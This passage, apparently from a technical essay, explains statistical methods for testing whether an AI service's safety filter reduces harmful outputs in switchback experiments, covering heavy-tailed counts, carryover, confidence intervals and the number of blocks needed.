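| Average counts, each day capped at 10 | 12/70 = 0.17 |
| Rank sum | 12/70 = 0.17 |
| Average counts without the highest and lowest day in each state | 9/70 = 0.13 |
| Average counts, at most five outputs per account per day | 3/70 = 0.043 |
| Average counts without the highest day overall | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| Average number of accounts with a harmful output | 1/70 = 0.014 |

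All of these tests are valid if the company chooses the statistic in advance.

Taking logarithms makes no difference here, although analysts often do it for skewed data. It shrinks large counts, but 200 is so much larger than the other seven that its logarithm still determines the result. Logarithms help more when the extreme count is milder. If the attack had raised the count to only 20, the difference in average logarithms would give a p-value of 0.33, while the difference in average counts would still give 0.51.

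Zeros cause another problem because zero has no logarithm. Analysts usually add a small constant to every count before taking logs, and the size of that constant can affect the results more than one might expect. If the constant is 1, going from 0 harmful outputs to 1 counts as much as going from 100 to 201. If it is 0.01, the same change counts as much as going from 100 to about 10,000.

The result of capping, which statisticians call winsorizing, depends heavily on the cap. In the example, a cap of 10 gives 0.17, a cap of 15 gives 0.46 and a cap of 20 gives 0.51. Online retailers have the same difficulty with customers who spend huge amounts. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) reports that estimates are very sensitive to the threshold and that there are no established guidelines for choosing it. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed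 distributions* (2016) found in experiments at eBay that capped estimates could change rapidly with the cap. It proposes modeling the extreme values instead, which changed whether the effect looked significant in two of its four examples.

Some capping or down-weighting may still be unavoidable. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data* (2021), based on work at Amazon, argues that aggressive versions of both are needed to control the variance. *STATE* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2024), based on work at the Chinese platform Meituan, instead combines machine learning with a bell-shaped distribution that has heavier tails than the normal distribution.

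These methods come from experiments that may randomize millions of customers, while a switchback experiment may have only 20 draws. A company shouldn't rely on the methods' standard errors with so few draws. It can still use one of their estimates as the statistic in a randomization test if it recomputes the estimate for every redraw. The p-value is then valid even if the statistical model behind the estimate is wrong.

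Ranks are the easiest choice to defend, because nobody has to pick a cap. *Robustness and Efficiency of Rosenbaum's Rank-based Estimator in Randomized Trials* (Ghosh, Deb and colleagues, 2021) compares the precision of ranks with that of the difference in averages, in large experiments where the treatment changes every outcome by the same amount. At worst, using ranks reduces precision as much as discarding 13.6% of the data and comparing averages. The equivalent loss is about 5% with normally distributed outcomes, and with heavy tails ranks are often more precise than the difference in averages. The paper also shows that it takes more corrupted outcomes to ruin the rank-based estimate than one based on trimmed averages, capped averages or medians.

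Ranking the counts doesn't remove the weekly cycle, however. In the example with ten weekdays and a free draw, the rank sum of the raw counts gives a p-value of 0.15, which is lower than 0.29 but still far from significant. The company can adjust the counts for the calendar first and then rank what remains. Ghosh and colleagues analyse a method of this kind, which ranks the residuals from a regression on information collected before treatment. In the weekday example, ranking the adjusted counts gives a p-value of 1/252.

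### Hundreds of requests from one person

Extreme days can come from a few people. *ServeGen* (2025) reports that 29 of one AI model's 2,412 clients made 90% of its requests, and that changes in these clients' activity explain much of the variation in total requests. Demand for harmful content can be concentrated too. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) studied 4,847 paid requests on the image-generation site Civitai. A fifth of the requesters posted about half of the requests, and requests for deepfakes of real people were more concentrated than other kinds.

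*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of repetition in a million conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The most common jailbreak prompt appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, an average of 18 times each.

This clustering makes a standard way of comparing counts unreliable. The method treats harmful conversations as independent events and models their count with a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. It then tests whether the on and off totals differ by more than chance would explain under that model.

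Suppose a useless filter is on for ten days and off for ten. Each of 20 attackers picks one of the 20 days at random and has 100 harmful conversations that day. If 11 attackers happen to pick off-days and 9 pick on-days, the totals are 1,100 and 900. A Poisson test treats these as 2,000 independent events and gives a p-value below 1 in 100,000, though the totals would have been equal if one attacker had happened to pick an on-day instead of an off-day. The test gives a significant result for any split other than ten and ten, which happens 82% of the time.

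In general, if users act independently and user *i* has *k<sub>i</sub>* harmful conversations, the true variance exceeds the Poisson variance by a factor of about

Σ *k<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup> / Σ *k<sub>i</sub>*.

If 99 users have one harmful conversation each and one user has 901, the variance is 812 times the Poisson variance, so the Poisson standard error is about 28 times too small.

Grouping conversations by user would fix the problem in the example with the 20 attackers, but it isn't enough if users act together. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts were exact copies of ones circulating online. Nixon and colleagues describe a model that had little activity until many users arrived in the same period, and suggest that some may have been linked accounts. A randomization test on block totals doesn't require knowing which users acted together.

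Counting affected accounts has a similar weakness. In the eight-day example, it lowers the p-value to 0.014 because the attacker used one account. If the attacker had spread the same 198 outputs over 50 accounts, day 5 would have had 52 affected accounts, and the p-value would be 0.51 again.

### Mostly zeros

Severe harms may be so rare that most days have none. The number of days with any harm then limits how low the p-value can be. Suppose a 20-day experiment has ten on-days, and harm occurs on only three days, all of them off-days. Even if the filter did nothing, there is a 10.5% chance that all three would be off-days, so no comparison of the on and off counts can give a lower p-value. This is true whether those days had one harmful output each or a thousand. If harm occurs on four days, all of them off-days, the p-value can be as low as 0.043.

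When severe harm is rare, counting it hourly instead of daily doesn't help if the mitigation is randomized by day, because this only adds more zeros. If more than half of the days in each state have no harm, both medians are zero, so comparing them can't show an effect. A rank test still works, but with so many ties it mostly compares the share of days with any harm. The company can run the experiment for longer or count a milder, more common kind of harm. However, the mitigation might reduce the milder harm without stopping the severe kind.

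### Typical harm and total harm

A statistic that is insensitive to extreme days is also insensitive to the mitigation's effect on those days. Suppose a filter cuts harmful outputs from 10 to 5 a day on nine days out of ten. On the tenth day, a skilled attacker learns from the filter's refusals, and harmful outputs rise from 200 to 300. Over the ten days, the service produces 290 harmful outputs with the filter always off and 345 with it always on, so the filter increases total harm by 19% even though it reduces harm on 90% of days.

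A 20-day experiment might go as follows.

| | Nine ordinary days | One attack day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on | 5 each | 300 | 345 |
| Filter off | 10 each | 200 | 290 |

A rank test gives strong evidence for the filter. Only 11 of the 184,756 possible schedules have a rank sum as low as the actual one, for a p-value of 0.00006. This result is correct in that the filter does reduce harm on most days, but the company would be wrong to read it as a fall in total harm. The difference in averages gives a p-value of 0.50, which neither supports the filter nor shows that it is dangerous. The experiment has only one attack day with the filter on and one with it off, so it allows a single comparison of attack days.

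Capping, trimming and counting accounts all carry the same risk. In the earlier table, dropping the worst day gave one of the lowest p-values, but that day had 200 of the experiment's 242 harmful outputs. Retailers may reasonably care less about one enormous order because they can learn little from it about their other customers, but a safety filter may exist to prevent days like the worst one.

The choice of statistic therefore depends on the decision. If the company wants to know whether the filter does anything, a rank test on calendar-adjusted counts is a good default. If keeping the filter depends on total harm falling, the average has to be the main statistic, even though the test may have little power. *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2021) notes that decision makers typically need to know the size of an effect, not just whether there is one.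 It adds that in online experiments, important effects can be so small relative to the noise that confidence intervals include zero even in large samples.

Whichever statistic it chooses, the company should publish daily harm counts alongside the p-value so that readers can see how much of the harm fell on the worst days. It can also stage its own attacks with the filter on and off, because waiting for enough real attacks could take years.

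## Testing and estimating the average reduction

A company that rejects the no-total-effect null has evidence that leaving the filter on would change harm in at least one period. Harm might still not fall on average, because the filter may help on most days and hurt on a few.

Suppose a service would have 10 harmful outputs on each of the next 20 days with its filter off. With the filter on, it would have 9 on 18 of those days and 19 on the other two, when attackers use the filter's refusals to refine their prompts. The daily average is 10 with the filter on or off. The company turns the filter on for ten of the days, chosen at random, and its setting on one day doesn't affect the number of harmful outputs on any other day.

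In 24% of such experiments, both bad days fall among the off-days. Every on-day then has 9 harmful outputs and every off-day has 10, so a test of the difference in averages gives the smallest possible p-value, 1/184,756. If one bad day falls among the on-days, the averages are equal, and if both do, the filter appears to increase harm. A company that reads a rejection as proof of an average reduction will therefore be wrong in 24% of such experiments, although the filter does change harm.

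A longer experiment helps if bad days remain as frequent and get no worse. With 200 days, 20 of them bad, the same test rejects less than 5% of the time.

### Dividing by the standard error

If the filter isn't equally likely to be on or off, a longer experiment may not correct the test's error rate. Suppose the company distrusts the same filter and turns it on for only 20% of days. The on-day average is then imprecise because it depends on relatively few counts, which vary a lot. But a redraw puts mostly off-days in the on-group, and their counts are steady, so the redrawn differences vary too little. A one-sided test at the 5% level then falsely finds an average reduction about 18% of the time, however long the experiment runs. If the filter is on for 80% of days, the redrawn differences vary too much, and the test loses power.

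The remedy is to studentize the statistic, which means dividing it by an estimate of its own standard error. For a difference in averages, the usual estimate is

√(*s*²<sub>on</sub> / *n*<sub>on</sub> + *s*²<sub>off</sub> / *n*<sub>off</sub>),

where *s*² is the variance of the counts in each state and *n* is the number of days. The company recomputes both the difference and the standard error for every redraw. In the example with 20% on-days, this lowers the false rejection rate in a long experiment from 18% to about 3%.

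*Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (Wu and Ding, 2018) shows that studentized tests keep the false-positive rate at or below its nominal level in large samples, even when the null hypothesis concerns only the average effect. The same test is exact for the null of no effect on any day, because the proof of exactness allows any statistic chosen in advance. But a small experiment can still miss the bad days altogether. If every observed on-day has 9 harmful outputs and every observed off-day has 10, the data include none of the days with 19, so the standard error cannot account for them.

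### Liu and Zhong's test of the average

Liu and Zhong adapt this method to carryover. Their proof covers blocks of equal length, each longer than the carryover horizon *m*, so each block can be its own section. The estimated reduction, *τ̂*, is then the statistic *T* from the conditional test, which divides each block's average by the probability of its setting and subtracts the on-blocks from the off-blocks. If there are *J* blocks, and block *j* has setting *Z<sub>j</sub>* (1 for on, 0 for off), probability *q<sub>j</sub>* of being on and average count *Ȳ<sub>j</sub>* after its first *m* periods, the estimated variance of *τ̂* is

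*V̂* = (1/*J*²) Σ<sub>j</sub> *Ȳ<sub>j</sub>*² [*Z<sub>j</sub>* / *q<sub>j</sub>*² + (1 − *Z<sub>j</sub>*) / (1 − *q<sub>j</sub>*)²].

The test statistic is *τ̂* / √*V̂*. The company holds the block averages fixed, redraws the settings with their original odds, recomputes both *τ̂* and *V̂*, and applies the plus-one rule.

*V̂* is conservative, meaning that on average it is too large, by the sum of the squared block effects divided by *J*². Nobody can estimate that sum without further assumptions, because no block is ever observed with the mitigation both on and off. With fair coins, *V̂* is the same for every redraw, so dividing by its square root doesn't change the p-value, but it can when the odds are uneven.

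This test can have little power when harm is high in both states, because *V̂* depends on the counts themselves and not on how much they vary. Suppose fair coin flips assign ten off-days with 100 harmful outputs each and ten on-days with 60 each. The two groups don't overlap, yet the p-value is 0.16. If the company first subtracts the 100 a day it expected from old logs, as in the earlier calendar adjustment, the p-value falls to 1/1,024.

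With daily blocks and hourly counts, the company can also test the average effect over all usable hours, at one chosen hour, or at every hour jointly. The joint test can detect a filter that removes 20 harmful outputs each afternoon and adds 20 each evening, changes that cancel in the overall average. But it requires estimating how the hours vary together, and with 18 usable hours, it needs at least 18 blocks for the required matrix to be invertible.

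### How extreme counts limit a test of the average

The large-sample proof needs a limit on extreme counts. Let *M<sub>j</sub>* measure the size of block *j*'s usable counts under always on or always off, whichever is larger (formally, the square root of the sum of their squares). Liu and Zhong assume that

(1/*J*) Σ<sub>j</sub> *M<sub>j</sub>*⁴

stays below some fixed number as the experiment grows. They also assume that the odds stay away from 0 and 1 and that the mix of block outcomes settles down over time.

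The fourth power makes this a strong restriction. If each experiment contains one attack far larger than the rest, the condition allows the worst attack in an experiment 16 times as long to be only about twice as large. Attacks ten times as large must be more than 10,000 times as rare, so the condition fails if they are only 100 times as rare.

Without such a limit, the test can falsely indicate an average reduction even in a long experiment. Suppose another version of the invented filter removes one harmful output on every day but one, and on that day adds as many as it removes on all the others combined. The bad day has 19 extra harmful outputs in a 20-day experiment and 199 in a 200-day experiment, so the average effect is always zero. In half of all experiments, whatever their length, the filter is off on the bad day. Every on-day then has 9 harmful outputs and every off-day has 10, so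 the test falsely indicates a reduction.

The exact conditional test needs no limit on extreme counts, but its null hypothesis is that the filter has no total effect in any period. A test of the average allows good and bad days to cancel out, but it must assume that no rare, unobserved day is bad enough to outweigh the rest. That is a substantial assumption for a safety filter, since a few attacks may account for most of the harm.

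A company can't verify the condition from one experiment, because any finite list of counts has a finite average fourth power. It can, however, check how much of *V̂* comes from a single block. In the eight-day example with an attack, the attack day's 200 harmful outputs account for 99% of *V̂*, so a large-sample result would be useless there.

### An interval for the average

Most companies also want to know how large the reduction is. Bojinov and colleagues estimate it from every period with an unmixed recent history. Let *A<sub>t</sub>* be 1 if the filter was on in period *t* and the *m* periods before it, and let *B<sub>t</sub>* be 1 if it was off throughout. Otherwise each is 0. For an experiment of *n* periods, the estimated reduction is

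*τ̂* = (1/(*n* − *m*)) Σ<sub>t</sub> *Y<sub>t</sub>* [*B<sub>t</sub>* / P(*B<sub>t</sub>* = 1) − *A<sub>t</sub>* / P(*A<sub>t</sub>* = 1)],

where the sum starts at period *m* + 1. If carryover ends within *m* periods and nobody anticipates the schedule, this estimate is unbiased. Dividing by the probabilities compensates for the periods that drop out because their histories are mixed.

Their variance formula applies to a design with a fair coin flip every *m* periods, except that the first and last blocks last 2*m*. Ignore the first *m* periods, divide the rest into *K* stretches of *m* periods, and let *S<sub>k</sub>* be the total harm count in stretch *k*. The conservative variance estimate is

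*σ̂*² = [8*S*<sub>1</sub>² + 32 Σ *S<sub>k</sub>*² + 8*S<sub>K</sub>*²] / (*n* − *m*)²,

where the sum covers only those middle stretches whose histories are unmixed. The large-sample 95% interval is *τ̂* ± 1.96*σ̂*.

This interval has the same weakness as Liu and Zhong's test. Suppose a 41-day experiment has one day of carryover, and a day has 100 harmful outputs if the filter was off both that day and the day before, and 60 if it was on both days. If the estimate is 40, a typical interval runs from −61 to 141. Subtracting the expected 100 from each day's count before computing the interval narrows it to between 5 and 75.

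Bojinov and colleagues assume a single ceiling on all counts, which is stricter than a limit on fourth powers. Every real service has such a ceiling, because it can produce only so many outputs a day, and the formula doesn't use the ceiling's value. But a very high ceiling allows extreme days, and in their simulations with extreme noise, the normal approximation was poor until the experiment was much longer.

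### Estimates from regression

Many analysts prefer to run a regression, and Lin and Ding (2025) show when this is justified in *Unifying regression-based and design-based causal inference in time-series experiments*. They regress each period's outcome on the current setting and several past ones, after rescaling each setting by its known odds. Each coefficient estimates how the setting a given number of periods ago affects the current outcome. If the odds never change, an ordinary regression with an intercept gives the same estimates.

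The regression doesn't have to describe the service correctly, because the coin flips justify the estimates. Lin and Ding calculate standard errors with the common Newey–West method, which allows for correlation between neighbouring periods, and prove that it is conservative in large samples. They too assume bounded outcomes, along with carryover that ends or fades quickly.

Each of their coefficients is an average over the other settings that the coin might have produced, so it describes the filter as used in the experiment, whereas a company usually wants to know the effect of leaving it on for good. The earlier filter that users get around, for example, cuts harm from 10 to 4 on its first day and does nothing afterwards. With a fair coin, today's setting lowers harm by 3 on average and yesterday's raises it by 3, which add up to the true total effect of zero. If the filter is on for only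 20% of days, today's setting lowers harm by 4.8 and yesterday's raises it by only 1.2, and the sum wrongly implies a lasting reduction of 3.6. Lin and Ding note that the coin's odds don't affect the coefficients if the effects of different days simply add up. They also extend the regression with terms for pairs of neighbouring settings.

The separate coefficients are still useful for finding carryover. Lin and Ding reanalysed the hedge fund's trading experiment in ten markets and found evidence of some effect in four. In two of those, the trading method used for the current order made no significant difference, but the one used two or four orders earlier did. One of these two markets had only 78 orders, which is few for a large-sample statistical method.

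A company that can switch several regions separately could instead use the regression in *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (Jiang and Ding, 2025), which is for experiments where many units each follow a randomly assigned sequence of treatments. Assumptions such as no carryover, or the same effect in every period, are written as restrictions on the regression's coefficients. The estimate becomes more accurate with more units, not more blocks, so the method doesn't help a company that can only switch its whole service at once. It also assumes that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another unit's outcomes, which would be false if attackers moved between regions.

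Jiang and Ding apply the method to a trial of a painkiller for period pain, in which each woman took the drug in two periods and a placebo in one. If there was no carryover, the drug raised the share of women who got relief by an estimated 51 to 58 percentage points, depending on the period. If the effect was also the same in every period, the estimate is 55 points, with a 95% interval from 42 to 67. A conventional model gave an estimate of 28 points, with an interval from 16 to 40. Both estimates show a benefit, and Jiang and Ding call the results broadly consistent, but the intervals don't overlap. Their test for carryover gave a p-value of 0.056, which is little reassurance that there was none, and the trial used too few different treatment sequences to estimate all the effects without assuming so.

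### Claims in one direction

An exact test can support a stronger conclusion than "the filter had some effect". *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) shows that many one-sided randomization tests are also valid for a "bounded null". Here, the bounded null is that the filter didn't reduce harm in any block, though it may have increased harm by any amount in some or all of them. Rejecting it is evidence that the filter reduced harm in at least one block.

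Harmful effects of the filter make a false claim of benefit less likely. Suppose first that the filter does nothing, and that the test compares the off-average with the on-average, with the number of on-blocks fixed. Now suppose the filter instead adds five harmful outputs to one on-block. The observed difference (off minus on) falls. The difference falls by the same amount in any redraw of the schedule that keeps this block on, and rises in any redraw that turns it off. Every redraw with a difference at least as large as the observed one therefore still has one, so the p-value cannot fall.

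The same argument works for the sections that the conditional test keeps, because each has only two possible averages, one with the mitigation on and one with it off. It doesn't automatically work for a studentized statistic, because a higher count also changes the standard error.

The company can also run the test in the other direction, to look for evidence that the filter increased harm in at least one block. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and Miratrix, 2017), recommends a rank statistic that is sensitive to extreme effects and can detect increases in harm even when the filter reduces harm on average. This statistic suits a filter that usually reduces harm but may increase it during attacks.

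The 2021 version also counts how many units a treatment affected. Its example compares 20 people exposed to benzene with 20 similar people who weren't, treating exposure as random within this matched sample. Caughey and colleagues are 90% confident that benzene damages the chromosomes of at least 15 of the 40. A company could use the method to claim that its filter reduces harm in at least a certain number of blocks, without assuming that the effect is the same in each. The average reduction would still be unknown, because the remaining blocks might have got much worse.

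### Intervals from repeated tests

A company can also use a randomization test to check whether a filter removes a specific number of harmful outputs a day. To test a reduction of 3, the company adds 3 to every on-day count. If the filter does remove 3 a day, this gives the counts the company would have seen with the filter off. It then runs the basic test on the adjusted counts. Repeating this for other numbers and keeping those that the test doesn't reject, which statisticians call inverting the test, gives a confidence interval.

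In the original eight-day example, the on-days had 2 to 5 harmful outputs and the off-days had 6 to 9, an average difference of 4. Suppose the company allows a 2.5% error rate in each direction. With 70 possible schedules, it can reject a proposed reduction only if adding that number to every on-day count leaves them all below the off-day counts or puts them all above. Adding less than 1 leaves them all below, and adding more than 7 puts them all above, so the interval for the reduction is 1 to 7.

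This interval assumes that the filter removes the same number of harmful outputs every day, which is implausible for counts. A reduction of 7, for example, would turn the off-day count of 6 into −1. A more natural assumption is that the filter removes the same share each day. To test a given share, the company divides the on-day counts by one minus that share, which is 0.5 for a reduction of 50%. The eight days then give an interval from 17% to 78%. This assumption is still strict, because a filter that blocks half of harmful outputs on average won't block exactly half every day. It also implies that an on-day with no harmful outputs would have had none with the filter off, whatever share the company tests.

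Part of the interval can still be interpreted without either assumption. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects every constant reduction below 2. By the bounded-null argument, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the filter's largest single-day reduction is at least 2, even if its effect varies from day to day.

For the average reduction, the company can invert studentized tests instead. *Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments* (2019) describes this approach and notes that the interval is valid in large samples. Each step of the inversion still adds the same number to every on-day, but the interval no longer requires a constant effect. Bojinov and colleagues find inverting exact tests somewhat difficult in practice and suggest their large-sample interval as an easier alternative.

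For the eight days, the usual large-sample formula gives an interval of 2.2 to 5.8, which is narrower than the exact interval but far too narrow for so few blocks. Suppose the filter would have raised the count from 6 to 40 on day 6, when it was off, and lowered it by 4 on each of the other seven days. The company would have seen the same data, but the filter would raise the count by an average of 0.75 a day, which lies outside both intervals.

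## How many blocks are needed: calculations and simulations

Eight daily blocks were too few for a trustworthy interval. Before starting, a company can calculate how many blocks it needs. The number of possible redraws sets the first limit.

### The smallest possible p-value

A randomization test counts the actual assignment among its redraws, so the p-value can't be lower than that assignment's probability. In the conditional test with fair coins, a company that keeps *J* sections has 2<sup>*J*</sup> equally likely redraws, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/2<sup>*J*</sup>. This is 1/16, or 0.0625, with four sections and 1/32, or 0.031, with five. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least five kept sections, as Liu and Zhong point out. A two-sided test needs six, as with paired days.

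Five sections make a rejection possible, but hardly likely. The actual assignment has to look better for the filter than all 31 others.

The test needs more blocks when the coin that assigns the filter is biased. Suppose a cautious company turns the filter on with 80% probability, independently in each block. With five blocks, the most likely split is four on and one off. Each assignment with that split has probability 0.8<sup>4</sup> × 0.2, or 8.2%, so the test can't reject at the 5% level however well the filter works.

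### Forty days with a coin flip every midnight

Suppose a company runs a 40-day experiment with daily blocks and flips a fair coin for each block to decide whether the mitigation is on or off. A section of the experiment must be at least one day longer than the carryover horizon, and the company can use it only if the mitigation was on for the whole section or off for the whole section.

| Carryover horizon | Sections | Chance of keeping each | Average number kept | Chance of keeping fewer than five |
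|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 of two days | 1/2 | 10 | 0.006 |
| 2 days | 13 of three days | 1/4 | 3.25 | 0.79 |
| 3 days | 10 of four days | 1/8 | 1.25 | 0.996 |

With a horizon of three days, the company would leave its users without the filter for 20 days on average and have almost no chance of a significant result.

Flipping the coin less often solves the problem. If the company flips once every four days, it has ten blocks and keeps them all. The lowest possible p-value is 1/1,024, and the filter is still off for 20 days on average.

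Each four-day block has only one focal day, however, because the company ignores the first three. Longer blocks waste fewer days but leave fewer coin flips. Which is better depends on how similar neighbouring days are. If the correlation between days *h* days apart is *ρ<sup>h</sup>*, and daily counts have variance *σ*², Liu and Zhong's formula for the variance of an average over *n* consecutive days is

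(*σ*² / *n*²) [*n* + 2 Σ (*n* − *h*) *ρ<sup>h</sup>*],

where *h* runs from 1 to *n* − 1. The last three columns of the next table use it to work out how many independent focal days, each with its own coin flip, would be equally informative.

| Block length | Blocks | Focal days per block | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 days | 8 | 2 | 16 | 10.7 | 8.4 |
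| 8 days | 5 | 5 | 25 | 11.2 | 5.9 |

If days vary independently, the longest blocks give the most information. But if one bad day is usually followed by another, extra days in the same block add little, and ten short blocks are better. With five blocks, there is also a one in 16 chance that all five flips come up the same way, leaving nothing to compare. Ten-day blocks would leave only four blocks, too few for the test ever to reject the null hypothesis.

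### Blocks needed to detect a given reduction

Let *τ* be the filter's true reduction and *s* the standard deviation of the block averages from all other causes. With fair coins and many blocks, the difference between the off-average and the on-average has a standard error of about 2*s*/√*J*. A one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true reduction is about 2.5 standard errors, which gives

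*J* ≈ 25 *s*² / *τ*².

If a filter removes 20% of harm and block averages vary by 20%, the company needs about 25 blocks. If the filter removes only 10%, the company needs 100. The formula relies on a normal approximation, so when it gives a small number of blocks, that number is only a rough estimate.

The choice of statistic can affect the number of blocks needed more than the noise does. Suppose a company's service has 100 harmful outputs a day with the filter off and 80 with it on, with a standard deviation of 20. The formula gives 25 daily blocks for a comparison of averages. Liu and Zhong also derive a power approximation for the studentized version of *T*, the statistic that divides by fixed probabilities. It gives about 530 blocks if the company uses the raw counts, and about 35 if it first subtracts 100 from each day's count, the number it expected based on old logs.

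### Where to put the coin flips

Bojinov and colleagues looked for the schedule that minimizes the worst-case variance of their estimate of the average effect. The worst case is when every count is at its maximum whether the mitigation is on or off. The best schedule is the one their variance formula assumes, with a fair coin flip every *m* periods and double-length blocks at the start and end. With 12 periods and a carryover horizon of two, the company flips the coin before periods 1, 5, 7 and 9.

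The spacing depends on how long carryover lasts in real time. If it lasts two hours, the company should flip every two hours, whether it records harm hourly or every half hour.

Moderate mistakes in the spacing of flips increase the variance only slightly. For 120 periods, a horizon of two and every outcome equal to 10, the variance is 26.7 with the best schedule, 27.8 with a flip every three periods and 34.0 with a flip every period. Bojinov and colleagues conclude that a company unsure of the horizon should guess slightly too long rather than much too short.

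This spacing suits their estimate but not the conditional test. For the service with 480 hourly counts and a six-hour horizon, the optimal schedule has 78 blocks, most of them six hours long. A section needs at least seven hours, so the company has to pair the short blocks, and half the pairs come out mixed. That leaves 21 sections on average, with six focal hours in each. With twelve-hour blocks, the company would keep all 40 sections, also with six focal hours in each.

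The best switching frequency also depends on whether random disturbances persist, according to *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (Wen, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Suppose there is no carryover, and the disturbances in the two halves of a day each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If the company switches only between days, the error in its estimate depends on the sum of the two disturbances, which has variance 3. If it also switches at noon, the error depends on their difference, which has variance 1, because a disturbance that lasts all day affects both the on and off periods and largely cancels. With a correlation of −0.5, the sum has variance 1 and the difference has variance 3.

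When carryover is large, switching less often is better, because frequent switching produces conditions unlike those under either permanent setting. Wen and colleagues built simulations from two 40-day datasets from a ride-hailing company, where most disturbances were positively correlated. They added effects of up to 15%, with half of each effect immediate and half through carryover. Frequent switching gave the most accurate estimates when the effect was zero or 2%, but switching once a day was most accurate when the effect was 15%.

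Those results concern the accuracy of an estimate. The schedules alternate strictly after one random start, so a randomization test could never reject the null hypothesis. Wen and colleagues also treat days as independent, which is more plausible for taxi rides than for attackers who come back the next day. Still, attacks on an AI service probably last for hours, which favours short blocks as long as the blocks are longer than the carryover.

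### How the tests perform in simulations

Liu and Zhong simulated experiments of 60 to 300 periods with 28 to 148 blocks, most of them two periods long. Outcomes trended slowly upward, and carryover lasted two periods. Under the null, always on and always off gave identical outcomes, but random noise disappeared for two periods after every switch. The basic test should therefore perform poorly, as it did when attackers probed the service after any switch.

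The simulations used Gaussian noise, which follows the normal bell curve, and Cauchy noise, which produces extreme values so often that its distribution has no average. In 1,000 runs of each setting, the conditional test rejected the true null about 5% of the time under both kinds of noise. The basic test could reject it too often, especially with Cauchy noise, and the large-sample test could reject it too rarely when there were few blocks. Among the tests that controlled the false positive rate, the conditional test had competitive power.

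Bojinov and colleagues also used Cauchy noise as their extreme case, with the horizon set to two periods. The estimate's distribution was far from normal with 120 periods (58 coin flips) but looked normal with 1,200 (598 flips). A company with daily blocks would need more than a year and a half for that many flips. Even 1,200 periods isn't a safe length, because the largest of many Cauchy values grows roughly in proportion to their number, so one period can dominate an experiment of any length.

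The carryover test has less power against long delays. When Liu and Zhong tested a horizon of two periods, power was highest if the extra carryover began in the third period, and lower if it appeared only after six to eight periods. To see why, suppose blocks last two periods and sections four. The block that the test redraws then lies three to five periods before the counts it uses, so the test can't detect an effect that takes six periods to appear.

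The anticipation test has more power when the effect is larger, but a longer experiment adds little power because the test mostly uses counts from around the cut-off.

Liu and Zhong tried choosing the horizon from the data in a simulated ride-hailing market with 300 cars and 300,000 requests, where each completed trip changes where cars are available. They compared a baseline price per distance with an identical price, one 50% higher and one twice as high.

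| Blocks | Requests per block | False rejections, same price | Power, price 50% higher | Power, price doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 120 | 2,500 | 0.060 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 60 | 5,000 | 0.052 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 0.043 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

Every row has the same number of requests, but the chance of detecting a doubled price falls from 98% to 48% as the number of blocks falls from 300 to 30. The false rejection rates come from 1,000 runs per row (50 simulated markets, each with 20 random schedules) and a fixed horizon of 250 requests. The power figures are less precise because they come from only 50 runs each, and they use a horizon chosen from the same data.

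More blocks help only if they are long enough. With 300 blocks and a horizon of 5,000 requests, each section must combine six blocks, so there are 50 sections, each with a 1 in 32 chance of being kept. The test keeps 1.56 sections on average and has a 98% chance of keeping fewer than five. In 227 of 1,000 runs, no section was usable. With 30 blocks of 10,000 requests, the test would have kept every section, with 5,000 focal requests in each.

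The market simulation also shows the danger of assuming a constant effect. Liu and Zhong inverted the conditional test to get 95% intervals. These contained the true average difference in at least 94% of runs in every setting except the one with 300 blocks and a doubled price, where they contained it in only 74%.

### What the simulations leave out

None of these studies simulates harm counts that follow a weekly cycle and come in bursts from a few users. Liu and Zhong, like Bojinov and colleagues, make the noise independent from one period to the next in their simpler simulations. Wen and colleagues use real data with correlated disturbances, but the outcome they measure is the total income of many drivers.

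Bursts of harmful outputs from a few users can greatly increase the number of blocks needed. Suppose an average day has 100 independent attackers, each causing one harmful output, and the number of attackers follows a Poisson distribution. The daily count of harmful outputs then has a standard deviation of 10. If an average day instead has four attackers, each causing 25 harmful outputs, the average count is still 100 but the standard deviation is 50. To detect a 20% reduction, the formula gives about 6 daily blocks in the first case and more than 150 in the second.

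A company should therefore simulate the experiment on its own logs from a time when the filter's state didn't change. It can draw a schedule at random, delete some of the harmful outputs in the on-blocks to imitate a working filter, run the planned test, and repeat this many times. The share of repeats in which the test rejects estimates its power. The company should also try deleting all of an attacker's harmful outputs rather than single outputs, and letting the deletions spill over into the next block. If it deletes nothing, the share of rejections estimates the false rejection rate.

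### Stopping early

Staff will want to look at the results before the test ends, but stopping at the first significant result raises the false-positive rate. Suppose a company uses the paired design and plans to look at the results three times. If the filter does nothing and there are no ties, the on-day in each pair is equally likely to have the lower or the higher count.

| Pairs so far | Stop if the on-day was lower in | False alarm rate of this look alone | False alarm rate so far |
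|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 8 | at least 7 | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 11 | at least 9 | 3.3% | 6.3% |

The false positive rate is well below 5% at each look but above 5% across all the looks combined. It keeps rising with more looks, and a company that repeated a 5% test forever would eventually reject any true null hypothesis.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among looks planned in advance, for example 1% halfway through and 4% at the end. The total chance of a false alarm then can't exceed 5%. But the limit on attainable p-values applies at each look, so a 1% test needs at least seven kept sections. If the company looks every day for 20 days and allows 0.25% each time, it can't stop before the ninth daily block.

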